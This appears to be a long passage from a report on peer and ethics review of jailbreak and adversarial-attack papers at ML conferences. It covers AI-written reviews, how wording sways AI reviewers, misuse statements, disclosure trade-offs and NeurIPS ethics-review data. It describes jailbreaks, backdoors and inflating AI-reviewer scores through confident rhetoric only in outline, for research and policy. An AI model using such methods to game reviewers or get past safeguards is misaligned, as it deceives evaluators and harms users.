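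A conference could test whether open review changes reviewers' behaviour by telling reviewers of randomly chosen papers that their reviews would stay private, then having experts grade the private and public reviews without knowing which were which. For attack papers, the graders could check whether reviewers had noticed that the attacks compared were given unequal numbers of tries, or that the judge used to score them was never checked. Until someone does this, the case for open review has to rest on what it offers readers and researchers, because any effect on reviewers' behaviour is a guess.

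### Reviews written with language models

ICLR's openness let outsiders estimate how many of its reviews were written by chatbots. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) used labels from a detection company that had classified 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. The conference allowed reviewers to use language models if they disclosed the use and took responsibility for the output, according to its *ICLR 2026 Response to LLM-Generated Papers and Reviews*.

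The 21% is probably too high. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, tested the same company's detector on reviews whose origin they knew. It caught 98.3% of fully AI-written reviews and never flagged a purely human one, but it labelled 3.1% of human reviews that a model had only polished as AI-written. Polishing can't explain much of the 21%, though. Even if a chatbot had polished all the remaining reviews at ICLR, correcting for these error rates would still put the fully AI-written share at about 19%. Reviews in which a person supplied the main points and a model wrote them up create more uncertainty, because detectors can label those as fully AI-written too.

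The AI reviews seem to have been less useful than the human ones for choosing papers. Among 8,015 papers that had both kinds of review, Baumann and colleagues found that a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time. For average AI scores, the figure was about 71%. This doesn't prove that the human reviewers were right, since area chairs may have recognised the AI reviews and discounted them.

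Baumann and colleagues generated their own reviews with AI models, and these often contained the same questions about very different papers. One model used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in the reviews ICLR received appeared in fewer than 1%. A question about how sensitive the method is to its settings fits any attack paper, and the authors can answer it with another table, but that table won't show that, say, the baseline had one try and the new attack had 50. The AI scores also agreed with one another much more than with human scores, so if several reviewers of a paper rely on similar models, an area chair may wrongly treat their agreement as independent.

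Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found a similar pattern across more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. Reviews written with a model's help were more lenient towards weaker papers, and ratings in fully AI-written reviews fell within a narrow range, both of which would benefit a weak attack paper.

Attack papers raise an extra confidentiality problem. A reviewer who pastes an unpublished jailbreak into a commercial chatbot may be sending it to the company whose model it defeats, before the authors have decided when to report it. NeurIPS forbids reviewers from sharing submissions with any model it hasn't approved.

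### What ICML's ban and experiment showed

ICML banned some reviewers from using language models, while its *LLM Policy* let the rest use them for limited purposes, such as understanding the paper. To enforce the ban, ICML used the hidden watermark described earlier, which caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers under the ban. ICML rejected 497 papers and at first linked all 506 reviewers to them, but later corrected the number of linked reviewers to 398. The other 108 were not reviewing as a condition of having a paper considered.

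The method was designed to avoid false accusations. ICML drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000, and estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole conference at 1 in 10,000. The method was much less reliable at catching every violation, since it worked mainly on reviewers who gave the PDF to a chatbot and copied out the answer. Enforcement also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. ICML deleted the offending reviews, so area chairs might have to find new reviewers for the affected papers. An attack paper could be rejected because a co-author broke the rules, even if no one had found fault with the attack.

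Rule-breaking was probably more common than the watermark could detect. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses. Of the respondents under the ban, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted to at least one prohibited use. Some of these violations may have been minor, and the respondents may not be typical of reviewers.

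The same study includes an experiment in which ICML randomly assigned some of its papers and reviewers to one policy or the other. The policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer.

This is good evidence that a ban like ICML's doesn't change much, but weaker evidence that using a model doesn't change much. If 60% of the reviewers with permission (an invented figure) and 22.5% of the others had used a model, use would have differed by only 37.5 percentage points between the groups, and the experiment would have shown less than half the effect of using one. Unchanged scores also don't show that the reviews were as good at finding mistakes.

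The *NeurIPS 2026 AI-Assisted Reviewing Experiment* should come closer to measuring review quality. For each paper, it randomly assigns consenting reviewers to one of three conditions: no model, a model with little guidance, or a model with more structured guidance. The same person can review some papers with help and others without. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing the condition. NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published results yet. The chairs' assessments are also an imperfect measure, because a long, fluent review can impress a chair even when neither the reviewer nor the chair has checked the experiments.

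The objections to AI reviews apply most strongly to careless ones, and good ones may already be better than what most authors get. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews of journal articles with reviews that well-paid experts wrote and that editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. Journal articles aren't conference papers about jailbreaks, but the result is hard to dismiss.

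AAAI 2026, another large AI conference, gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside its human reviews. According to Baumann and colleagues, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to make technical errors and dwell on minor issues.

For attack papers, a labelled extra review of this kind seems better than reviewers secretly using a model. A model can read the whole appendix and the judge's code, which human reviewers aren't required to open, and an area chair who knows where the review came from can check its claims. ICLR has also used a model to comment on human reviews. Baumann and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received such comments in 2025 updated their reviews. Such comments could help when a reviewer writes only that a threat model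 is unrealistic.

### Whether AI reviewers reward confident wording

Authors who follow the advice to claim only what their experiments support may do worse with an AI reviewer. In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite 120 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 in twelve ways, such as making claims of novelty more assertive or more cautious. The rewrites were meant to keep the science the same. Five AI reviewers then scored the originals and the rewrites.

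Wording that tied the findings more closely to the settings tested lowered the overall score by 0.29 points on average, while broader wording raised it by 0.14. More cautious claims of novelty lowered it by 0.35 points, and more assertive ones raised it by 0.19. An instruction to review strictly lowered all the scores by more than a point but didn't consistently make the reviewers less sensitive to wording.

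The effects depended heavily on the reviewing model. Averaged over all six kinds of change, the more restrained versions scored about a third of a point lower when Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed them and almost the same when GPT-5.5 did. The rewriting models could also alter captions, tables and the interpretation of results, but the automatic checks covered only things like citations, code and figures. Some rewrites may have changed the substance, in which case the reviewers were right to score them differently. Li and colleagues tested only AI reviewers, so their study doesn't show that human reviewers are less impressed by confidence.

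A loss of 0.29 points from one reviewer in four would lower a paper's average by only about 0.07. If all four relied on such a model, the average would fall by 0.29, which is more than the 0.25 it rises when one human reviewer goes from 5 to 6. Attack authors would then have a reason to describe their results as applying to "language models" when they had tested only two, even though NeurIPS and ICML tell reviewers to reward openness about limitations.

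Area chairs can correct for this if they read the reviews instead of just averaging the scores. ICML told authors in 2025 that the text of a review matters in the end, not the score. When a reviewer marks down a jailbreak paper for its narrow scope, the chair can check whether the reviewer has named a model or an attacker that the paper's claims require. If the paper's claims don't cover them, the reviewer is penalizing it for claiming too little, and the chair can set the complaint aside.

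## Writing about possible misuse

An attack paper can make accurate claims, compare its method fairly and still help somebody do harm. The main venues all ask authors to consider this risk, but they differ in how much they require authors to write about it.

### What the venues require

| Venue | What authors must provide | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | An answer to a checklist question about good and bad effects on society | Any discussion can go anywhere in the paper, but counts towards the page limit in the main text |
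| ICML 2026 | An impact statement | A separate section at the end, outside the page limit |
| ICLR 2027 | Agreement to a code of ethics; an ethics statement is optional | Before the references, up to one page, outside the page limit |
| ACL Rolling Review | An answer to a checklist question about risks, with a section reference or a justification | Anywhere in the paper |

NeurIPS began with the strictest rule, a compulsory broader impact statement in 2020 that had to cover benefits as well as harms. The checklist question that replaced it in 2021 covered only "potential negative societal impacts", as Ashurst, Hine and Sedille (2021) report, and authors could answer "no". In its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), NeurIPS expected papers to discuss possible harms and ways to reduce them. In the 2026 handbook, it asks authors to consider the harm their work could do. NeurIPS is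 firmer about security in its code of ethics, where it wants researchers to take "concrete steps to recommend or implement" protection if an application could open up a vulnerability.

ICML still requires the statement but supplies a sentence that authors can copy if their work has only the usual consequences of advancing the field. The sentence mentions many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Using it in an attack paper would be unwise. ICML's *Research Ethics* excuses authors from covering every speculative misuse of a general-purpose method, but asks them to identify and discuss risks that come directly from their own method. An attack is meant to make a model misbehave, so its misuse is hardly speculative. ICML also warns that the copied sentence will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

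ICLR lists "potentially harmful insights" among the topics an ethics statement might cover, but leaves authors to decide whether their paper needs one. It describes its code of ethics as principles rather than prescriptive rules. ACL Rolling Review gives adversarial attacks as an example of a security risk that authors should discuss, and suggests publishing defences alongside attacks, restricting access to models or monitoring for misuse. ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without review if their authors systematically fail to back up their checklist answers.

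*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) comes closest to asking for a remedy. When a new attack might give malicious people too much power, the journal expects the paper to include defences or other ways to reduce the harm. If editors applied this rigidly, they would reject papers about flaws that nobody knows how to fix, which are among those people most need to know about.

### What authors wrote when they had to

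The 2020 rule produced a large set of statements by people who attack and defend models. *Adversarial for Good?* (2021) searched the titles of all 1,918 papers accepted in 2020 for words such as "attack", "poison" and "robust". The search found 154 papers. After reading them, the study kept 91 on attacks that interfere with a model, theft of models, or defences against either. It left out attacks on the privacy of training data.

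The four researchers first read most of the 16 papers that NeurIPS had singled out for special mention, and wrote a list of questions based on the themes they noticed. All four then answered the questions for each of those 16 papers. Two of them, chosen at random, did the same for each of the other 75. They settled disagreements by discussion. They had also wanted to record whether authors assumed that technology is neutral, but dropped the question because they couldn't judge it reliably.

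Of the 91 papers, 88 had a statement. The other three had a note that the work was theoretical or had no foreseeable consequences for society.

| What the statement contained | Papers out of 88 |
|---|---|
| Mainly the paper's conclusions or plans for future work | 58 |
| At least one negative impact | 45 |
| A security harm | 23 |
| Another harm to society | 13 |
| Harms of the wider field | 13 |
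| Environmental harm | 5 |
| A specific application | 36 |
| Limitations of the paper | 22 |
| Citations of other work | 28 |
| The ethics of doing the research | 5 |

The rule clearly got authors to write something, but two-thirds mostly repeated what was already in the paper. Only about a quarter mentioned a security harm, usually that an adversary might use a published attack. That share seems low for a field that studies adversaries, but the 91 papers include both attacks and defences, which the study doesn't report separately. If most of the papers that mentioned no security harm were about defences, attack papers mentioned such harms more often than the total suggests.

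The figure for research ethics is the most surprising, because an attack can hurt people before anyone publishes it. Researchers may test it on a live public service, extract real people's private data, or pay workers to read disturbing output. Careful design can prevent some of this. In one experiment on recovering private training data, the researchers planted invented records and tried to extract those. Another team avoided real-world systems so that no user would be harmed. That choice limits what the team can claim about deployed services, so authors need to explain whether they prioritized user safety or realistic testing, and why.

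### Is robustness always good?

The researchers also looked for two assumptions behind the 88 statements. They found the first, that models should resist attack whatever their use, in 62 statements. Eleven rejected or qualified it, and the researchers couldn't classify the other 15. They found the second, that attackers are bad and defenders good, in 38. Eight took a different view, and 42 were unclear.

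The objection to both assumptions is that some systems should fail. A person who alters their photographs so that a government's face-recognition system can't identify them is carrying out an adversarial attack, and a more robust system would leave that person worse off. *Adversarial for Good?* lists other beneficial uses of attacks, such as testing a model for bias or finding out whether a company trained it on somebody's data without consent. Authors who think of attackers only as criminals are unlikely to consider who might need the attack.

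That seems right, but the researchers' label, "robustness as a final value", is too strong. They applied it to statements in which authors called robustness a prerequisite for using AI in safety-critical work. An author who wants robust models because they make cars safer values robustness only as a means to safety. Such an author may have overlooked surveillance without believing that surveillance systems should be robust. The researchers say their conclusion holds only if the statements accurately reflect what authors value, but people writing a compulsory paragraph may write what they expect reviewers to accept.

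They also found military funding behind 32 of the 91 papers, and said that authors generally didn't discuss how their funding might affect the impact of their work. They didn't test whether the funding influenced the papers' content.

### After the statement became optional

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) used a program to search the 2021 NeurIPS papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion of impact in 768 papers, or 32.9%. The program may have missed some. The team read a dozen of the other 1,566 papers and found no discussion of impact, but the sample was so small that the true share could still be close to half.

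Even half of papers in 2021 would be low compared with the 2020 figure for adversarial papers, although the 2021 figure covers every subject. NeurIPS dropped the requirement and began counting the discussion towards the page limit in the same year, so the figures can't separate the effects of the two changes. ICML has since kept the requirement and doesn't count the discussion towards the page limit, so lack of space is no excuse for omitting it, but authors can still copy a stock sentence.

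Liu and colleagues then read a random sample of 231 of the discussions. In 33, the papers' authors mentioned malicious users. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26, and had put one into practice in five. In 18, they said that theoretical work has no impact on society. Others left the problem to the people who would apply the method, to future researchers or to their subfield as a whole, arguing that their paper added nothing to well-known risks.

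That last argument can be a good one if the attack paper supports it. If three public tools already do what the new attack does, the paper may add very little danger. But it has to name those tools and compare them with the new attack, because other people publishing jailbreaks doesn't show that this one is harmless.

### Security papers in language processing

For *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 papers from 2019 to 2024 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. They searched for "security" together with terms such as "adversarial", "backdoor" and "inversion", and chose relevant papers from the results. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave. An inversion attack reconstructs private data from information a model exposes.

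They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers, even though their test was generous. A paper passed if it had a section on ethics, whatever the section contained. If it had none, they read the introduction, limitations and conclusion, then searched the whole text for words beginning with "ethic".

Of the papers examined, 37% mentioned misuse. Backdoor papers mentioned it most often and adversarial papers least often. Several defence papers claimed that their work carried no risk, and one paper described misuse as impossible. Another pointed out that attackers could study a published defence to learn how to get round it.

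Lent and colleagues also report that none of the 80 papers discussed dual use, but they counted dual use separately from misuse. They define misuse as violating a technology's intended purpose, as when a criminal uses a researcher's attack on the public. They define dual use as a technology having both legitimate and illegitimate uses, traditionally civilian and military ones. A paper that said only "criminals could exploit our attack" would therefore count under misuse but not dual use. ACL Rolling Review defines dual use much more broadly, to include harm from a technology that works as intended, harm from its mistakes, and deliberate misuse. The 37% would count as discussing dual use under that definition.

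The survey covers a good part of its field, including 70 of the roughly 200 security papers that Lent and colleagues estimate the main language-processing venues published in the period. But they took papers from search results sorted by relevance, so the sample isn't random. It is also a weak guide to jailbreak papers, because "jailbreak" wasn't a search term, only 20 of the papers date from 2024, and many of the models under attack were older ones, such as BERT, that aren't chat models.

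### Why the two samples don't show a trend

Comparing the studies could suggest either a decline or an improvement in how authors address risk. In 2020, 3 of 91 papers lacked a statement, while 41 of 80 papers in the later survey lacked any discussion of ethics. The case for an improvement is that security harms appeared in 26% of the 2020 statements and misuse appeared in 37% of the papers in the survey.

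Neither comparison works. The 2020 authors had to write a statement, and a paragraph that only repeated the conclusions still counted as one. The language-processing authors published under various rules over six years, including 2020. The two groups of researchers also searched for papers differently, covered different kinds of attack and asked different questions about them. Finding a trend would require applying one set of questions to attack papers from a single conference over several years. Learning what review contributed would also require the papers as first submitted, which neither study had.

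### A paragraph that reviewers can check

Here is an invented example of the usual misuse paragraph: "Malicious actors could misuse our method. We hope that publishing it will raise awareness of the weaknesses of language models and encourage stronger defences."

An author could paste this into any jailbreak paper. Nothing in it is false, and a reviewer can't do much with it except ask for more. Suppose the same authors had written this instead:

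"People who can reach a chatbot only through its website gain most, since the attack takes about 20 messages and requires no special access. Anyone who can run an open-weight model gains little, because they could already retrain it not to refuse. Earlier papers described the basic idea, and we add a program that automates it. The program raised the success rate on one service from 12 to 41 of 100 requests. We publish the method and results but withhold the program and the 41 successful conversations. Developers can reduce the risk by running their filter on whole conversations instead of single messages. In our tests, this stopped 33 of the 41 attacks and blocked 2 of 100 harmless conversations."

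A reviewer can now question specific claims. An earlier paper may have already automated the idea, in which case the new one adds less danger but also contributes less to science. The method section may be so detailed that withholding the program achieves nothing, which is more likely now that AI agents can rebuild a published attack in half an hour. The reviewer might also ask whether the filter would still stop 33 attacks if the attacker knew about it. The last two sentences of that risk paragraph would have been hard to write without running an experiment, so requiring this kind of paragraph may improve the research as well as the wording.

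Lack of space is a poor excuse for the first version, because the second has only about 120 words. According to Liu and colleagues, the median statement had 136 words in 2020, and the median statement in the main text had 113 in 2021.

General questions about harm don't produce informative discussions of misuse. Lent and colleagues discuss an earlier checklist that asks whether anyone could use a piece of work for military purposes, to oppress people or to manipulate them. They say the answer for security research will typically be yes. A question that nearly every attack author answers the same way can't help a reviewer tell a dangerous paper from a harmless one. It would be more useful to ask who can do something after publication that they couldn't do before.

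Authors should also consider who is exposed. English appears in 97% of the papers Lent and colleagues examined, yet they cite studies in which attackers bypassed a model's safeguards by using languages with little training data. In their view, researchers who test attacks in a minority language without consulting its speakers may be treating the language as a mere tool, but a long wait for consent leaves those speakers, and everyone else, open to attack. Lent and colleagues offer no general answer, and it's hard to see one. A paper can at least report whom its authors consulted.

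### Does publishing an attack raise awareness?

The usual justification for publishing an attack is that defenders need to know about it. Lent and colleagues found that researchers in the area generally accept this argument, even when they disagree about the risks. The argument is often correct. Most security specialists reject secrecy as a defence because a flaw is difficult to keep secret, and keeping it secret gives users a false sense of security and prevents other researchers from working on it.

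But the argument depends on several claims that authors rarely support. One is that defenders don't already know about the problem. Every developer of a large chatbot knows that jailbreaks exist, so they learn something from another one only if it works in a new way or gets past a defence they trusted. Another is that defenders can use what they learn. Lent and colleagues classed 36% of the papers as closed-source in practice, because they came with no code or linked to an empty or missing repository. They think this favours attackers, who will find the time to rebuild a method when busy defenders won't. AI agents have probably narrowed that gap by making methods easy for both to rebuild.

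Once an attack is disclosed, defenders have to act before attackers do. Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 report by the security company Rapid7, which found that attackers had exploited more than half of widely exploited software flaws within a day of disclosure. This shows how fast attackers can act, but not how often they exploit disclosed flaws, because the figure covers only flaws that became widely exploited. Fixing a model can also take much longer than fixing ordinary software, because there may be no line of code to correct and retraining may cost too much.

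A rough calculation shows how much the time needed for a fix matters. Suppose defenders take *D* months to fix a flaw once they know about it. If researchers publish, attackers can use the flaw for those *D* months. If researchers keep quiet, there is a probability *q* that attackers find it anyway and exploit it for *L* months before defenders notice, followed by the same *D* months of repair. Publication then leads to less exposure when

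*D* < *q*(*L* + *D*).

Suppose a fix takes three months, and attackers who found the flaw themselves would exploit it secretly for nine months before work on the fix began. Publishing is then better than secrecy if the chance of independent discovery is above 25%. If the fix takes 27 months, the chance has to be above 75%. The calculation assumes that attackers read the paper at once and do equal damage every month, and it leaves out the option of warning the developer first. Still, it suggests that raising awareness is a good reason to publish a flaw that defenders can fix quickly or attackers are bound to find, and a weaker reason to publish an obscure flaw with no known remedy.

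When an attack protects people from a harmful system, researchers should worry about informing the defender rather than the attacker. If they publish a way to evade face recognition, the company that runs the system also learns of it and may close the gap that the people it targets were relying on.

Authors who say they hope to raise awareness could therefore name the people they expect to inform and what those people can now do. They could write "Developers who filter single messages should test whole conversations" instead of "We hope to raise awareness," which doesn't commit them to anything. The more specific sentence gives developers a task, and reviewers can ask whether doing it would help.

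## When a paper is flagged for ethics review

When a reviewer flags a paper for ethics review, volunteer ethics reviewers judge the ethical concern but do not assess the science. Most of the published evidence on this process comes from NeurIPS. This evidence covers papers on every subject and does not count attack papers separately.

### From flag to decision at NeurIPS

Suppose a jailbreak paper reports an attack on a company's customer-service chatbot and prints the prompts that worked, but doesn't mention whether the company knows. In 2026, NeurIPS reviewers could raise a major concern like this in two ways. If they wanted an expert opinion, they ticked one of eight areas, in this case "safety and security". If they were already sure of the concern, they ticked a different box and took it to the area chair, who could ask for changes in the final version or reject the paper. NeurIPS treated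 a failure to discuss dual use as a clear concern of this second kind, so an attack paper that doesn't mention misuse may not reach an ethics reviewer.

NeurIPS asks reviewers who flag a paper not to lower its score before the ethics review, while the concern is still unconfirmed.

Each ethics reviewer takes up to five papers. NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024) tell them to confirm or reject the flagged concern, look for concerns that the first reviewers missed, and judge whether the authors have done enough to reduce the risk, even if some remains. Like TMLR, NeurIPS said in its 2023 guidelines that a dangerous new attack should come with defences or other safeguards. An ethics reviewer of the chatbot paper might confirm the concern and suggest that the authors contact the company and remove the prompts.

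According to its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) scheduled the main ethics review for 6 to 20 July, ending two days before authors received their reviews. Emergency ethics reviewers handled later requests until 13 August, ten days after the authors' discussion closed. NeurIPS promises authors a chance to respond, but a late flag could leave them very little time.

Ethics reviewers only advise, and the program chairs rarely reject a paper on ethical grounds. When they have, according to NeurIPS, the authors received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit. The chairs have also accepted papers conditionally, requiring specified changes before the acceptance becomes final. For example, they could accept the chatbot paper on condition that the prompts are removed.

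NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and when a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews. This protects authors from a mistaken accusation, but outsiders can't tell how the conference treated a particular attack unless the paper's authors disclose it.

### Sorting the flags first

At ICML, the area chair assesses each flag before any ethics reviewer sees it. The chair can dismiss the flag, settle the matter with the reviewers and authors, request an ethics review, or send a question of research integrity to the program chairs (ICML, 2026). ICML suggests dismissing a flag if the harmful use is only one of many possible applications of a general method, which is rarely true of an attack.

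ICML requires reviewers who flag a paper to explain their concerns in detail. A paper that goes to ethics review gets two ethics reviewers. If they find a problem that the authors can't fix, an ethics chair acts as a third reviewer, and the program chairs decide.

None of ICML's flag categories fits attack research well. The example under "privacy and security" concerns personal data. ICML lists prompt injection under research integrity, but there it means an author's attempt to manipulate the review. Flags in that category skip ethics review, so a reviewer who chose it for a paper that studies prompt injection would send the paper to the wrong people.

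In 2023, ICLR gave priority in ethics review to flagged papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10. It reviewed the ethics of a lower-scoring paper only if the committee was considering acceptance. ICLR apparently required further revisions to five papers as a condition of acceptance. It accepted the others once their authors had clarified matters, or rejected them on technical merit. This approach saves ethics reviewers' time, but researchers with a weak paper on a dangerous attack get no ethics advice before they submit it elsewhere.

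Early sorting can remove many mistaken flags. ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024) describe ethics review at that year's conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where attacks on language models were one of three prominent themes. Reviewers and editors flagged 391 papers, and the ethics chairs sent 75 on for full review. Some authors then withdrew their papers or had them rejected without review. An ethics reviewer and a chair together assessed 56 papers and found a problem in all but one. But the chairs were partly confirming their own selection, and nobody checked how many of the 316 papers they didn't send on had real problems.

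### The counts at NeurIPS

| Year | Papers flagged | Share of submissions | Reported consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | No total given; 13 received ethics reviews | – | 7 conditional acceptances, 4 rejections |
| 2021 | 265 of 9,122 | 2.9% | 8 conditional acceptances, 1 rejection |
| 2022 | 474 of 10,858 | 4.37% | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 dataset papers |
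| 2023 | 502 of 13,321 | 3.77% | None given |

The 2020 process was a pilot with 22 ethics reviewers. They saw only flagged papers with strong technical reviews, according to the program chairs' account quoted in Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021). That helps explain why 11 of the 13 papers faced consequences. Liu and colleagues write that NeurIPS couldn't reject a paper solely on ethical grounds until 2021, but the chairs, who made the decisions, reported four rejections for ethical reasons in 2020.

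In 2021, NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, even those unlikely to be accepted. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that they wanted all authors to benefit from the advice. All eight papers given conditions for acceptance were eventually accepted. The chairs rejected one other paper because its authors couldn't realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

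The 2021 row covers only the main track, while the 2022 and 2023 rows also include the datasets and benchmarks track, where flags are more common. The main-track rate was 2.9% in 2021, 3.48% in 2022 and 3.20% in 2023. The 2023 ethics chairs took that year's lower overall rate as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. However, the main-track drop from 2022 to 2023 is small enough to be chance, and a new requirement that reviewers name a specific area of concern may have deterred some careless flags.

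Even the totals are uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports 500 flagged papers across the two tracks, but NeurIPS (2023) gave a preliminary count of 474 for the same year. Main-track flags for privacy and security, the category closest to attacks, rose from 63 in 2022 to 91 in 2023. But 80 of the 2022 papers had no area marked, so some of the rise probably comes from the new requirement to mark one.

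NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published counts of flagged papers for 2024 to 2026. At the 2023 main-track flagging rate, about 690 of the 21,575 submissions in 2025 would have needed ethics reviews. With two reviews per paper and five papers per reviewer, that would take 276 ethics reviewers.

### What the reviews found in attack papers

Bengio and colleagues list poor handling of security flaws among the kinds of problem that came up most often in 2021. Their example is research that attacked publicly deployed systems without adequately telling the organisations involved before publication. They don't give a number. NeurIPS now expects authors to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, so the chatbot paper's authors would know what was expected of them.

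The 2021 ethics reviewers weren't well matched to attack papers. Ninety-two of the 105 had expertise in discrimination and bias, a concern flagged in 34 papers. Only 34 had expertise in privacy and security, which reviewers flagged in 51 papers. An expert on biased datasets may not be able to tell whether a published jailbreak gives criminals anything new.

Liu and colleagues, in the study that also examined impact statements, analyzed all 96 public ethics reviews from 2021, which covered 50 papers. They read most of the reviews to find recurring themes, tested their categories on a subset, and then classified every review. The 50 papers included every accepted paper with an ethics review and a few rejected papers whose authors had agreed to publication. The reviews of the other 215 flagged papers, all rejected or withdrawn, weren't public.

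About 22% of the reviews raised policy questions, such as missing documentation or a missing discussion of harm. About 70% raised issues that called for more judgment, such as surveillance or bias. Two-thirds recommended adding something to the paper, and only six recommended removing something. Twenty-six recommended steps to reduce a harm, while 49 recommended identifying or discussing one.

Several of the examples involve attacks. One ethics reviewer thought that a paper on a privacy attack should ideally have included a defence, or else a fuller discussion of whether existing protections might work. Another wanted an example removed from a paper on model stealing, which means copying a model by sending it queries. A third paper presented a method for reconstructing a network from its answers. Its authors agreed that such methods were dangerous, and promised to add a discussion and suggest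 ways to reduce the risk.

In 14 reviews, the ethics reviewer remarked that the problem applied to a whole field or type of technology. Some saw this as a reason not to reject the paper, while others still expected its authors to address the problem. A jailbreak paper could easily get either response, because its authors can nearly always point to other jailbreaks.

Authors replied to 56 of the 96 public reviews, and whenever a reply was called for they were willing to accept at least some of the suggestions. But it is easy to promise changes while a decision is pending, and as Liu and colleagues point out, the committee verified changes before acceptance only when it had made them a condition. The public reviews also make authors look more responsive than they were overall. Across all 452 ethics reviews that year, authors replied to 140. If both counts treated replies in the same way, authors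 replied to 58% of the public reviews and only about 24% of the others.

### Would another committee have flagged it?

The experiment in which two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same 882 papers also tested the flags. One set of reviewers flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the two sets had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

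23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.57.

An overlap of three papers is about five times what random flagging would produce on average, and random flagging would produce three or more only about 2% of the time, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Even so, a paper flagged by one committee had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. With so few papers, the true figure could be from about 3% to 35%.

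Across the conference, only eight papers had flags from more than one reviewer. Our chatbot paper might or might not get an ethics review, depending on who happened to read it.

When a second committee doesn't repeat a flag, the flag may have been a mistake, or the second committee may have missed a real problem. Both kinds of error occurred. Bengio and colleagues describe reviewers who flagged papers they disliked, for instance because the results were poorly presented. Others flagged plagiarism, which the form wrongly listed as a matter for ethics review. In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without naming an area, and the ethics chairs saw no ethical problem in 103 of them. But in both years, the chairs' keyword searches of the submissions also found papers with real problems that no reviewer had flagged.

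Ethics reviewers agreed with each other more often. The published percentages for 2021 papers with two ethics reviews work out as follows:

| Question | Both said yes | Split | Both said no | Split expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the paper have an ethical issue? | 39% | 26% | 35% | 50% |
| Have the authors adequately acknowledged it? | 18% | 35% | 47% | 46% |

In 61% of the papers, at least one ethics reviewer saw no issue, and in 42% of those the other disagreed, which gives the 26% (0.61 × 0.42 = 0.256). The last column shows how often two people would have split by chance, if each had answered independently with the same overall share of yes answers. The ethics reviewers split about half as often as chance on whether there was an issue. They improved on chance much less when judging whether the authors had acknowledged it, which is what attack-paper authors most need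 to know when they write about misuse.

The second row should be read with some caution. If both reviewers saw no issue in 35% of papers, and at least one complained in 82% that the authors hadn't acknowledged the issue, then in at least 17% of papers a reviewer marked the authors down for not acknowledging a problem that neither reviewer saw. Some reviewers probably misunderstood the question, or ticked the box because there was nothing to acknowledge.

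### Why flagged papers get in less often

NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 25.6% of all submissions. The gap among reviewed papers is wider, because the 25.6% figure includes submissions withdrawn or rejected before review, which could not be flagged.

NeurIPS accepted about 42 of the 265 papers flagged for ethics review. At the general acceptance rate, it would have accepted about 68. The chairs rejected only one paper on ethical grounds, so formal rejections explain very little of the gap of about 25.

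Some of the gap must come from reviewers who flagged papers they already disliked. Careless authors may also produce weak experiments and weak discussions of harm. For example, an attack paper with an unvalidated judge and no discussion of misuse could be flagged, yet be rejected solely because of the judge.

A flag may still hurt a paper's chances. An area chair might reject a borderline paper to avoid an ethical dispute, and authors might withdraw when they see the flag. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers, compared with 20% of submissions overall. At ACL in 2024, authors sent 19 of the 24 papers with minor ethical issues on to the conference for a decision, but only 7 of the 26 with serious ones. The ethics review may have deterred some of the others, though some may have held back because of poor technical reviews. The acceptance rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

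NeurIPS already has better data for this question, because 39 of the duplicated papers were flagged by only one of the two committees. The conference could compare the committees' decisions on each of those papers, which would control for differences between papers. Reviewers who flag papers they dislike would still distort the result, and 39 papers are too few to reveal a small effect. For a cleaner test, NeurIPS could assign ethics reviewers to a random half of the unflagged attack papers.

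### Advice or enforcement

NeurIPS's ethics chairs have generally wanted ethics review to educate researchers. Bengio and colleagues described the 2021 reviews as "educational, not prohibitive", and the 2023 guidelines included the line "Ethics should guide, not limit scientific discovery". Luccioni and colleagues preferred setting norms to penalizing researchers whose work was technically important. They worried about fairness across countries, because laws differ and many researchers have no access to an ethics board.

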